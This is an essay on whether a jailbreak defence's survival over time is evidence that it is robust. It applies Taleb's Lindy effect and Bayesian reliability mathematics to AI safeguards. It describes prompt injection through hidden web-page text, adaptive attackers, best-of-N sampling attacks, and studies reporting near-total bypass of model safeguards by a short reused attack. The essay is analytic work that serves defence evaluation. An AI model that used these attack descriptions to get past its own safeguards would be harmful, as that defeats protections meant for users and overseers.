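# Survival over time as evidence that a jailbreak defence is robust: Taleb's Lindy argument and adaptive attackers

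## Taleb's claim about survival, and the defences it is applied to

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer expected future the longer they have already lasted. For example, a proverb that people have repeated for a thousand years will probably outlive last year's advertising slogan. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, popularised the idea and argued that long survival is a sign of robustness. In security, where nobody can observe robustness directly, a record of what has not yet gone wrong is often most of the evidence there is. It is less clear whether long survival is a sign of robustness in the defences that companies put around AI models, because attackers probe those defences, learn how they work and change their methods.

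### From comedians to books

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to discuss news of their trade. "Lindy's Law", an article by Albert Goldman in the June 1964 *New Republic*, described their theory of television careers, which was almost the reverse of the modern effect. They thought a comedian has a fixed stock of material and uses some of it up with every appearance. By this theory, a comedian who took on a weekly programme would struggle to get past the first season, while one who kept to specials and guest spots might work into old age.

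The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot kept the name but reversed the law in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). In his version, however much a person has produced so far, on average the same amount is still to come. The philosopher Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, remarks that it is unclear whether Goldman and Mandelbrot were describing the same principle. The two seem to differ, since exposure shortens careers in Goldman's version but predicts longer ones in Mandelbrot's. Goldman's version is also of some interest for security, because a safeguard that strangers can study may weaken each time it appears in public.

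In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb separated the idea from the length of a human life and extended it to anything without a natural upper limit on its lifespan. In the passage that Ord quotes, Taleb expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. If it lasts ten more years, he expects a further fifty. He writes that such things are "aging" in reverse, and that "The robustness of an item is proportional to its life!" He also writes that every year without extinction "doubles the additional life expectancy", which does not fit his figures. Ten more years in print raise the expected remainder from forty years to fifty, or one year for each year survived. He may have meant the expected total lifespan, which rises from eighty years to a hundred, or two years for each year survived.

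Exact equality between past and future is not essential to the claim. Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, a short mathematical appendix, supposes that lifetimes follow a power law, so that the probability of lasting beyond age t falls in proportion to t^(−α). A thing that has reached age t then has an expected total life of

α / (α − 1) × t, for α greater than 1.

With α = 2, the value Taleb calls reasonable, the multiplier is 2, and a ten-year-old technology has an expected ten years left. With α = 3, the multiplier is 1.5, and the same technology has an expected five years left. Taleb cares less about the exact number than about expected remaining life increasing with age. Ord shows that this increase can happen without the technology itself growing any stronger.

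Taleb limits the claim to what he calls the non-perishable: books, ideas, technologies and religious practices. Each day that a perishable thing such as a human body survives leaves it fewer days to expect, whereas each day that a non-perishable thing survives may mean more to come. A printed copy of the *Iliad* is perishable because paper rots, but someone can always make another copy of the poem. Taleb accepts that some technologies age, but argues that "those technologies that were prone to aging are already dead", so the old ones still in use are a selected group. He also told an audience, in a conversation published by Talks at Google (2019), that the effect "doesn't work for all domains". Anyone who applies it to a new field therefore has to argue that the field is suitable.

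### Why survival should indicate robustness

Taleb gives his fullest argument for inferring robustness from survival in *Skin in the Game* (2018), in the chapter "An Expert Called Lindy". He defines fragility as sensitivity to disorder, and treats time as equivalent to disorder because a longer period contains more accidents, rivals, changes of taste and bad luck. Anything that has survived a long time has therefore coped with a good deal of disorder, and coping with disorder is what makes a thing robust. Much of the argument's appeal is that it would let people judge whether something is robust without knowing why it held up.

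*Working With Convex Responses* (2022) defines a system as fragile if it is harmed, beyond some threshold, by variability in its surroundings, and antifragile if it benefits from variability. The difference depends on how harm grows with the size of a shock. A teacup survives a hundred drops of one centimetre but breaks at a single drop of one metre, although the total height is the same, because damage rises faster than height. A mixture of small and large drops is therefore worse for the cup than a series of medium drops with the same average height. A muscle is antifragile within limits, because it gains more from a few heavy lifts than from the same total weight spread over many light ones. A robust system falls between the two, and shocks leave it largely unchanged.

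This gives Taleb two ways of finding out whether something is fragile. One is to wait and see whether it lasts, which is the approach the Lindy argument takes. The other is to look at the response curve. *Working With Convex Responses* explains that the harm from greater variability is proportional to the curve's concavity (how sharply it bends downward), and one can measure concavity without knowing how likely each shock is. For a safeguard, the equivalent would be to raise the attacker's effort step by step and record how fast the defence fails.

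The argument needs only robustness, not antifragility, but the two are easy to confuse when discussing safeguards. A filter that nobody updates can at best be robust. If its owners study each attack and improve the filter, what gains from the attacks is the combination of the filter and its engineers. *Working With Convex Responses* makes a similar point about evolution. Natural selection is antifragile because a more volatile environment favours robust species over those that depend on particular conditions, but the species that die out gain nothing.

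Taleb's chapter also contains a qualification that short retellings tend to drop. According to sive.rs' notes on *Skin in the Game*, Taleb writes that lasting is a hint, after the fact, that things are somewhat robust, "conditional on their being exposed to harm". Eliason's highlights from the same book include a different condition, that life expectancy lengthens with time "conditional on survival". This second condition adds almost nothing, since a thing that has perished has no future to estimate. The exposure condition matters because survival without exposure to harm is weak evidence of robustness. If two porcelain bowls are both two hundred years old, but one family has eaten from its bowl every day while another has kept its bowl in a locked cabinet, the first bowl's age is better evidence of strong porcelain because the cabinet protected the second.

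Taleb reasons about exposure in the same way elsewhere. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) describes exposure as a filter that removes harmful risk-takers from a system. The paper is about people whose gambles hurt others, but the logic also applies to defences, because a filter can sort only what passes through it. In a line from Eliason's highlights, Taleb defends age-old processes because they have survived "trillions of high-dimensional stressors". He is counting the number and variety of stresses, whereas a simpler version of the argument would count years. The sive.rs notes, however, attribute to him the unqualified claim that "everything that survives survives for a reason", which is safe enough if the possible reasons include nobody having tried to break it.

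On this reading, calendar time is a proxy for exposure, the total attack or stress a thing has faced. It is a fair proxy for a book, because readers, critics and competing books arrive at a fairly steady rate. It may be a poor proxy for a safeguard, because a company could run a defence for two years on a product that no attacker cares about, then move it to a popular product and see more attacks in a weekend than in those two years.

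### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the defences against them

Developers train the language models behind chatbots and AI assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher instructs its chatbot not to reveal the ending of a new detective novel. A reader asks it to write a letter in which the murderer apologises to the victim's family. The chatbot treats this as a writing exercise and signs the letter with the murderer's name. A universal jailbreak is a trick that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

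In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, turn the model against its user's intent. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a page comparing garden sheds, and the page's owner has added a line in white letters on a white background telling any AI system to recommend a particular brand. The summary then recommends that brand. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here and may never find out. The attack is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. A biased shed recommendation does little damage, but an attacker could do much more harm through an assistant that can also send email or spend money.

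A defence is any measure meant to stop either kind of attack. Most fall under four headings:

- Instructions in the prompt. The developer places text ahead of the conversation, telling the model what to refuse or to ignore any commands it finds inside documents. This costs almost nothing, and an attacker can try to argue the model out of it.
- Training. The developer adjusts the model itself, using examples of attacks paired with the desired response, so that refusal becomes part of how it behaves.
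- Filters. A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks whatever it judges harmful.
- Limits on what the system can do. An email assistant might be able to draft messages but not send them, or might lose access to private files once it has opened a page from a stranger.

Instructions, training and filters all depend on some model judging text correctly, but limits on what the system can do don't have to. If the assistant has no means of sending email, an attacker who has taken complete control of the model still cannot make it send one, although the user cannot use it to send email either.

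Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The attackers may be employees, outside specialists, members of the public competing for a prize, or other AI models. How much red teaming reveals depends heavily on whether the attackers are adaptive, meaning that they study a particular defence and change the attack until it works. Suppose the publisher, embarrassed by the letter, adds a filter that deletes any answer containing the murderer's name. The filter may stop every attack in a test that uses a fixed list of last month's tricks. An adaptive attacker notices that answers vanish only when they would contain the name, and asks for the murderer's occupation instead.

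Books rarely face opponents who search them for a fatal flaw and try again after each failure. Some of Taleb's other examples, especially religions and ideas, do have determined opponents, so hostility alone does not exclude safeguards from his argument. Safeguards differ because an attacker can run thousands of trials against one, see each result almost at once, and pass a working method to others.

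### The inference under test

It is unclear whether anyone has applied the Lindy effect to jailbreak defences in print, but security writers have made related arguments by drawing on biology. *The Cyber Immune System* (2025) is the closest to Taleb. It treats attackers as stress-testers and compares penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own network attacked, to vaccination, because a controlled dose of harm leaves the system stronger. But the strength it describes comes from continual response and repair, so it gives more reason to trust a defender who keeps learning than a defence that has survived unchanged.

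*Insights from Nature for Cybersecurity* (2014) draws a gloomier lesson from the same source, which is that attack and defence both keep evolving, so no security solution is effective forever and some work very well only for a short period. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) goes further and argues that cyber defences age. It reasons that nobody can falsify the claim that a given security measure helps, so organisations keep adding measures regardless of the long-term consequences. Waste and complexity build up, much as an octopus accumulates genetic damage that shows only after it has bred. If that is right, age counts against a defence, or at least against the accumulated controls around it.

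These analogies disagree because they draw on different facts about living things: immune systems learn, bodies wear out, and parasites find new ways in. Using the immune system as the model for a safeguard assumes that the safeguard also learns, which is much of what needs to be shown.

The following argument is therefore a reconstruction and should not be taken as Taleb's own view of AI safeguards. It applies his reasoning about books to jailbreak defences and keeps the exposure condition, because the argument is much weaker without it.

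1. Over time, things meet disorder, and disorder tends to break the fragile ones.
2. So if a thing has been open to harm for a long time and has not broken, it probably has some robustness.
3. If the thing is also non-perishable, its expected remaining life grows with the time it has survived.
4. A jailbreak defence is non-perishable.
5. This particular defence has faced serious attack for a long time, and no attack has broken it.
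6. The attacks still to come will be broadly like the attacks it has already faced.

Conclusion: this defence is probably robust, and the longer it has held, the longer one can expect it to go on holding.

Premises 1 to 3 condense Taleb's own. He does not state premise 6, but a conclusion about the future needs something like it. The premise is easy to overlook for books, because the next decade's readers will resemble the last decade's closely enough. When a defence's attackers learn, however, it is a substantial claim about what they will do.

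The conclusion has two halves, and one can be true without the other. A defence might have been robust against everything anyone tried and still fall next month to a new method. Both halves are claims about what is probable, so one well-known defence collapsing after a long run does not refute them, just as one forgotten classic does not refute the claim about books. It would count against them if defences with long records generally fell as readily as new ones when attackers put the same effort into both.

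In everyday use, the inference is shortened to the claim that a safeguard can be trusted because it "survived thousands of hours of red teaming". This improves on an appeal to age in one respect, because it counts hours of deliberate attack and so directly addresses the exposure condition. An hour of attack by a skilled person exposes a filter to far more of the relevant disorder than an hour of ordinary use. But two thousand hours could mean two hundred volunteers each spending ten hours on tricks they already knew, or ten specialists spending five working weeks on a single filter and changing their approach after every failure. The specialists' failure would be much better evidence that the filter is robust.

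## How survival can be evidence of robustness: lifetimes and hazard rates

Premise 3 of the reconstructed argument is that a non-perishable thing's expected remaining life grows with the time it has survived. Whether this is true depends on how the chance of failure changes over a lifetime, and Ord works out the conditions. His most useful result for safeguards is that long survival can be evidence of robustness even if the surviving thing is getting weaker.

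### Survival functions and hazard rates

Suppose a hundred companies install a filter on their chatbots on the same day, and each leaves it unchanged until somebody breaks it. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that something lasts beyond time t. If sixty filters still hold after six months, S(6) is about 0.6. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something fails, given that it has lasted until then. If three of the sixty break in the seventh month, the hazard rate for that month is 3 in 60, or 5%, because it counts only the filters that were still holding when the month began.

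Survival can also be measured in units other than months. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how far AI agents will assist with illicit tasks, measures it in attack strategies. The hazard is then the chance that the next strategy breaks the agent, given that all the earlier ones failed.

In the simplest case the hazard rate is a constant, k, and everyone knows its value. Survival then follows an exponential curve:

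S(t) = e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718.

If k is 0.058 per month, half the filters fail in the first twelve months and half of the remainder fail in the next twelve. A filter that has lasted five years has the same even chance of lasting another year as one installed this morning. Radioactive atoms behave like this. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) reports that species of even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and cattle, do too, so how long such a species has existed gives no indication of how soon it will die out. A constant hazard produces no Lindy effect, and people who knew that a safeguard's hazard was constant and knew its value would learn nothing more from the safeguard's record.

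Expected remaining life shrinks with age when the hazard rate rises, as it does for adult humans, and grows when the hazard rate falls. The second case is the Lindy effect in its broad form. Taleb makes the same division in a blog post, *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), with the exponential curve as the border between the two cases.

### Power laws, means and medians

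The narrow form of the Lindy effect is more demanding, because remaining life has to grow in proportion to age. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, calls the growth of expected remaining life "anti-aging" and connects it to Pareto's law, the power law that economists use to describe the distribution of wealth. If the expected remaining life is always p times the age, the survival function is

S(t) = (m / t)^α, with α = 1 + 1/p,

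where m is the shortest lifetime the law covers. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the idea to signals from possible alien technology, adapts Eliazar's derivation. It writes the expected remaining life in terms of S(t), sets this equal to a constant times the age, and differentiates both sides. The result is a hazard rate of α/t, which halves every time the age doubles, and only a power law has a hazard rate like that.

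Eliazar also gives a version for the median, the point that a thing has an even chance of outlasting. If the median remaining life is always q times the age, then

α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q).

Under the survival function, something of age t lasts until age (1 + q)t with probability (1 + q)^(−α). Setting that probability to one half gives the formula.

Mandelbrot's and Taleb's rule of thumb, that the future will be as long as the past, holds for the mean remaining life if α = 2 and for the median if α = 1. Ord points out that it cannot hold for both at once. With α = 2, a filter that has lasted twelve months has a mean remaining life of twelve months, but a median of only about five, because a few very durable filters pull up the mean. With α = 1, the median is twelve months and the mean is infinite.

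*An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect*, an online post, derives an infinite mean lifetime and asks readers to find the error. A commenter replies that the result is correct and that the median is still finite. The median is the better measure for safeguards because the mean depends heavily on the chance that a filter will last for centuries, about which nobody has any data.

### A constant hazard that nobody knows

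Ord's central case shows that a hazard rate can fall even if nothing gets tougher as it ages. For example, three hundred filters might look identical from outside but be of three kinds, with a hundred of each. Weak filters have a 50% chance of breaking each month, middling ones 10% and strong ones 1%, and these chances never change.

About 61 of the 300 filters break in the first month, a failure rate of 20%. After a year, almost all the weak filters and about 72 of the middling ones have broken, but about 89 of the strong ones remain. The failure rate among the survivors is now about 3% a month. An observer who cannot tell the kinds apart should therefore trust a year-old filter far more than a new one, even though each filter is exactly as strong as when it was installed.

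Ord's version has a continuous range of strengths. The hazard rate k is constant but unknown, and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. For any particular k, the chance of lasting beyond t is e^(−kt). Averaging this over all the possible values of k gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

When Kt is large, e^(−Kt) is close to zero, so S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). This is a power law with α = 1, the value at which median remaining life equals age.

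Suppose K is 1 per month, so that the worst defence lasts a month on average. The chance of lasting twelve months is then about 1 in 12, and the chance of lasting twenty-four is about 1 in 24, so a defence that has lasted twelve months has an even chance of lasting twelve more. If K is only 0.1 per month, Kt is not large after a year and the approximation is poor. The median remaining life is then about twenty-one months rather than twelve, because the observer ruled out very weak defences from the start.

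The same thing happens with real machines. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, reprinted from 1963) examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled records suggested that the failure rate fell with time. When the records were separated by aircraft, each aircraft had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed between aircraft.

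### Evidence of robustness and growth in robustness

Ord distinguishes causal increases in robustness, where the object itself changes, as when an institution learns from each crisis, from evidential ones, where only the observer's estimate changes. A radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life is a purely evidential case, since each hour without a decay is a reason to think the half-life is long, but the atom stays the same. Taleb's phrase "aging in reverse" suggests a causal increase, but the Lindy effect does not require one, and Ord notes that fragile things can be Lindy as well as antifragile ones.

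When a population contains specimens of different strength, survival is evidence of strength because weak specimens fail early, so the survivors are stronger on average. Taleb's old technologies are a group selected in this way. The same reasoning applies equally well to a single defence whose strength is unknown. The observer's guesses about k take the place of the population, and survival makes the pessimistic ones less likely.

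A company whose filter has a good record can conclude that it probably bought one of the better filters. But a filter does not become harder to break while it is left unchanged. To find out whether something has also grown stronger, Ord suggests inspecting the individual object or running repeated experiments on it, because the survival curve can be the same whether the weaker objects fail early or each object strengthens with age.

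Winnowing also appears in jailbreak data. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker tries many random variations of one forbidden request until one gets through. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed an experiment that ran such attacks on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that the model was still refusing fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if each attempt has the same chance of success. Across the whole set, the share of requests still refused usually followed a power law, because a minority of requests were extremely hard to get through.

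Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the power law has exponent b exactly when the density of success chances near zero behaves like p^(b−1), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Ord's uniform distribution is the case b = 1. If very resistant cases are rarer, so that b = 3, the median remaining life is only about a quarter of the age. How much an observer can learn from survival therefore depends on how common very resistant cases were to begin with.

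In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) often found exponents below 1. At such values, a model that has refused a request a hundred times has a better than even chance of refusing it in all of the next hundred attempts. Using a hundred attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after a thousand with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

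In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the simple power law. He attacked five open models of between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and his data fit a model in which the exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts. If he is right, past resistance still predicts further resistance, but less than proportionally.

These results show that the mechanism exists in jailbreaking, but they don't show that defences are Lindy. The experiments track the refusal of a single request, whereas a defence has to refuse every forbidden request and may be only as good as its weakest refusal. The attempts were also independent, and Biroli notes that his model does not describe attacks in which each attempt builds on the last.

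### How much a clean record can support

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a version of the same result in the early nineteenth century by asking how confident anyone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If every proportion of black balls was equally likely at the start and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). After ten white balls that is 1 in 12, and after a hundred it is 1 in 102. The run has about an even chance of continuing for another n draws.

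Software engineers know this as the problem of what to conclude from a test with no failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, supposed that a program has run for a time t0 without failing and that the observer began with no preference among failure rates. The probability that it runs for a further time t is then

t0 / (t0 + t).

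Setting t equal to t0 gives one half, which is the Lindy result again, derived without relying on books or antifragility. For a defence that has survived twelve months, the formula gives a 92% chance of lasting another month, 50% for another year and 17% for another five years. A 95% chance of lasting another year would require a record of nineteen years.

Littlewood and Strigini drew a pessimistic conclusion from the formula. Aviation rules of the time asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and an observer with no other evidence would have to see a billion hours without failure before the median time to failure was that long. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the wait, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, a program runs for a thousand hours without failing. To conclude that its median life is a million hours, the observer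 must have believed before the test that it had a nearly even chance of lasting that long.

A clean record can also be weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, since software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. A thousand failed jailbreaks that are all variants of one idea are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated ones. One cautious response, used by Salako (2025) in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, is to consider a collection of starting beliefs and calculate the lowest probability of future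 failure-free operation that any of them yields.

### Gott's argument and Taleb's absorbing barrier

The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived a Lindy-like rule without using hazard rates. If someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the first half, when the thing has more life ahead than behind. There is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95%, which puts the thing's remaining life between 1/39 of its current age and 39 times that age.

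Gott tried the method on the Berlin Wall during a visit in 1969 and predicted it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. He also tested the 95% interval on the 44 plays running on Broadway on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted range.

For a defence that has held for twelve months, the 95% interval for its remaining lifetime runs from nine days to thirty-nine years. That interval is probably correct, but it is too wide to be much use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the defence. Ord adds that Gott's method would seem to succeed even for human beings, who show no Lindy effect. If someone estimated each person's remaining years once in every year of that person's life, and always guessed their current age, exactly half of the estimates would be too low and half too high. But the method would give a five-year-old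 five more years and an eighty-five-year-old another eighty-five. Errors like these are large, and anyone who knows something about human lifespans can make much better estimates.

The argument also assumes that people ask about a safeguard at a random point in its life, but they tend to ask just after its launch or just after a similar one has failed.

Taleb proposed another mechanism in an unpublished 2021 manuscript, which Ord summarises. Each thing's robustness drifts up and down at random, and its life ends if its robustness ever falls to a minimum, called the absorbing barrier. For example, the cafés on a street might all open with the same savings, which then rise or fall unpredictably each month with no overall trend. A café closes when it runs out of money, so one that has been open for thirty years probably has a good deal in the bank. This model produces a power law with α = 1/2,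 a very strong Lindy effect in which the median remaining life is three times the current age.

The assumption that robustness can rise or fall is realistic for AI models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that the point release after Fable 5 lost most of the gain. The assumption that robustness has no overall trend is harder to defend. If every café also loses a little money in an average month, the survivors' chance of closing each month eventually becomes constant, and a café's age no longer helps predict how much longer it will last. Attackers who steadily improve relative to a defence would have the same effect.

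### When the hazard rises

The most obvious objection to applying the Lindy effect to safeguards is that attackers improve, so a defence's hazard rate must rise. Rising hazard does not by itself defeat the argument. Ord considers a hazard rate of k·t^β, where β controls how steeply the hazard climbs with age and k is again unknown, with all values from 0 to K equally likely. Averaging over k gives, for large t,

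S(t) ≈ (β + 1) / (K·t^(β+1)).

This is still a power law, with α = β + 1. The median remaining life of a thing that has reached age t0 is

t0 × (2^(1/(β+1)) − 1).

| Hazard rate | Effect of doubling the age | Median remaining life | At 12 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (β = 0) | Hazard unchanged | 1.00 × age | 12 months | 24 months |
| Rising in proportion to age (β = 1) | Hazard doubles | 0.41 × age | 5.0 months | 9.9 months |
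| Rising as the cube of age (β = 3) | Hazard rises eightfold | 0.19 × age | 2.3 months | 4.5 months |

Even in the bottom row, the two-year-old defence has a longer expected remaining lifetime than the one-year-old. Each defence becomes easier to break over time, but one with a high k would almost certainly have failed already. As a defence survives, the evidence that its k is low accumulates faster than its hazard rate rises, so the argument can hold even when attackers improve.

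Still, with β = 3, the rising hazard cuts a year-old defence's median remaining life from a year to about ten weeks. An owner who assumed that remaining life equals age would be far too confident, even though the direction of the inference was right.

The result also depends on how k and age combine. In Ord's formula, better attackers multiply the hazard, so a defence that starts out ten times as strong as another remains ten times as strong. A new method of attack might instead add the same hazard to every defence. Past survival would then carry no information about the added hazard, and once that made up most of the total, a defence's long survival would no longer predict that it will last. The better objection to the Lindy argument is therefore that attackers may improve in ways that make earlier differences in strength irrelevant.

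### Two limits on the effect

Ord gives two conditions under which the Lindy effect fails even though the scale of the hazard is unknown.

The effect fades if the hazard rate is certain to be above some minimum. Winnowing shifts the observer's belief towards lower hazard rates, and it stops when no lower rate is possible. In the example of the three hundred filters, the failure rate among survivors drops from 20% towards 1% but never below it, because even the strong filters break at that rate. However old a filter gets, its median remaining life never exceeds about sixty-nine months.

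Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, behaved like this in the jailbreak data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that attackers could get every request past it within the permitted number of attempts. No requests were resistant enough to form a long tail, so success rose faster than any power law would predict. Such a pattern is easy to misread, however. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to an exponential after many attempts, and Biroli argues that this may only reflect the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and its hazard rate looks like a minimum even if harder requests exist outside the list.

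The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. Human mortality does this in later life, which may be why people are not Lindy even though nobody knows at birth who is robust. The same could happen to a defence if, for instance, the volume of attacks against it kept doubling at regular intervals.

### A defence with a known flaw

Survival can still be informative even if, as most security specialists would assume, any filter or trained refusal has some flaw that a determined attacker could find. Knowing that a flaw exists shows only that the hazard is above zero. The first limit, which is Ord's, requires the hazard to be above some definite positive number, and his derivation still works if zero itself is excluded.

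A system can have a flaw that almost never causes a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of running. Users met these faults by accident. An attacker searching for a fault could find it much sooner, so the figure does not apply to jailbreaks.

Knowing that a defence has a flaw does remove the hope of permanent safety. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory of certification that starts from confidence that a program has no faults and derives a conservative prediction of failure-free running. The chance of surviving n further trials is the chance that the program is fault-free, plus the chance that it is faulty but gets through all n trials. The first part stays the same as n grows but the second shrinks, and a defence with a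 known flaw has only the second.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, calculate the worst-case chance of surviving a further period, given an estimate of the number of remaining defects and the length of testing so far. Such a bound follows from how long a flaw is likely to stay hidden. A flaw that shows itself at rate k has a chance e^(−kT) of staying hidden for a period T, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that period is k·e^(−kT). This is largest when k = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), because a flaw with a higher rate would probably have been found already and one with a lower rate seldom causes failures. For one flaw and twelve months, the bound is about 3% a month, and it halves when the period doubles. On this model, which assumes constant rates and representative tests, a long survival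 therefore justifies some trust in a defence even if it has a flaw.

"Known to have a flaw" can also mean that somebody already has a working attack, in which case the defence has failed and its past survival is no longer a reason to expect more. It is harder to judge a defence that nobody has yet broken but whose close relatives have all been broken. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* concludes that even the most-tested frontier models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", and that successful attacks work within the first one or two steps. Findings like these are a reason to set the minimum hazard well above zero for similar defences under similar attack.

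Suppose an observer believes that sustained attack breaks any defence of this type within three months on average. The hazard is then at least one third per month, and the median remaining life is at most about two months, whatever the defence's age. If the observer is right, such a defence has at most about a 1 in 3,000 chance of lasting two years. If one does last that long, an observer who wasn't absolutely certain of the minimum hazard should start to suspect that either this defence is unusually strong or nobody had been attacking it very hard.

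## Counting attacks instead of years

To tell an unusually strong defence from one that attackers have ignored, an observer needs to know how heavily the defence has been attacked and how likely a weaker defence would have been to survive the same attacks.

### How much a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form,

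odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a robust defence would pass the test, divided by the chance that a fragile one would. Suppose a company thinks a filter is equally likely to be robust or fragile, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a robust filter always passes.

If the test is weak, a fragile filter might pass it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a pass raises the company's confidence that the filter is robust from 50% to about 53%. If the test is strong and a fragile filter passes only 5% of the time, the ratio is 20, and the same result raises confidence from 50% to about 95%.

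Any filter, robust or not, will survive a year in which nobody attacks it. Surviving such a year therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the filter is robust.

Many weak tests can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Twenty-nine independent runs of the weak test would have a combined ratio of about 21. But a filter could pass the same fixed list of tricks every day for five years and have little more support than it had after the first day.

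How informative a test is depends on how many times more often robust filters pass it than fragile ones, and a harsher test doesn't automatically raise that ratio. If robust filters pass only 60% of the time and fragile ones 3%, the ratio is still 20.

Asking a model directly for something forbidden is a very weak test of its safeguards. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one short attack, reused for every request, it complied with up to 99.4%. Even millions of refusals of direct requests would have been almost no evidence about how the model would respond to that attack.

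### Attack as the clock

Ord points out that the mechanisms behind a Lindy effect can apply directly to quantities other than time, such as the number of people who have bought an album. For a defence, the natural quantity is exposure, H.

His mixture model still applies if one measures the unknown hazard k, and its maximum K, per unit of attack instead of per month. Once KH is large, the chance of surviving H units of attack is close to 1/(KH), so the median remaining exposure is about equal to the exposure so far. In this model, for example, a filter that has withstood 2,400 attempts has about an even chance of withstanding 2,400 more.

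The attackers determine how quickly those attempts arrive. Suppose the filter spent two years on an obscure product that drew 100 attempts a month, and its owner now moves it to a popular one that draws 10,000 a day. An estimate based on age gives the filter another two years, but one based on attempts gives it another 2,400 attempts, which will arrive in just under six hours.

Attack pressure may also grow steadily on a single product, as more people learn the techniques and automate them. Ord does not make the following calculation, which is original here but uses his model throughout. Let the number of attempts per month double every D months. The total exposure by age t is then proportional to 2^(t/D) − 1. The median remaining life, m, is the time it takes this total to double:

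2^((t + m)/D) − 1 = 2 × (2^(t/D) − 1).

Solving for m gives

m = D × log₂(2 − 2^(−t/D)).

As t grows, 2^(−t/D) shrinks towards zero, so the logarithm approaches 1 and m approaches D. However old the defence gets, its median remaining life never exceeds one doubling time, because while pressure keeps doubling, each doubling period brings slightly more attacks than all the time before it.

If attack pressure doubles every 6 months and the defence has lasted 24 months, the estimate of how much longer it will last is 24 months based on age, but 6 × log₂(1.9375), or about 5.7 months, based on exposure.

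| Age of the defence | Median remaining life by age | Median remaining life by exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 5.7 months |
| 48 months | 48 months | 6.0 months |

The four-year-old defence in the bottom row has faced seventeen times as many attacks as the two-year-old one, so it is probably much stronger. But it can expect to last hardly any longer from now on than the two-year-old one, because it will also face much heavier attack. Ord found that the Lindy effect disappears when hazard grows exponentially, as it does here. This is true of survival measured in months, but the effect remains when survival is measured in attacks.

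Slower growth in attempts weakens the Lindy argument less. If attempts per month rise in a straight line from zero, total exposure grows with the square of the defence's age. Its median remaining life is then 0.41 times its age, so it still increases as the defence survives longer. The figure is the same for a hazard that rises in proportion to age.

The rate of attack can also fall. If attempts halve every six months, a defence that has lasted two years has already faced fifteen-sixteenths of all the attempts it will ever face, and on this model it has about a 94% chance of never breaking. That forecast depends on attackers having lost interest, and it would no longer hold if they came back.

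The six-month ceiling depends on all values of k being equally likely at the start. If very resistant defences are rare, so that survival falls as the cube of exposure, the ceiling drops from one doubling time to a third of one, or two months in the example. Attack pressure also cannot double forever. The calculation is more useful as a warning against relying on a defence's age than as a forecast of how long a particular product will last.

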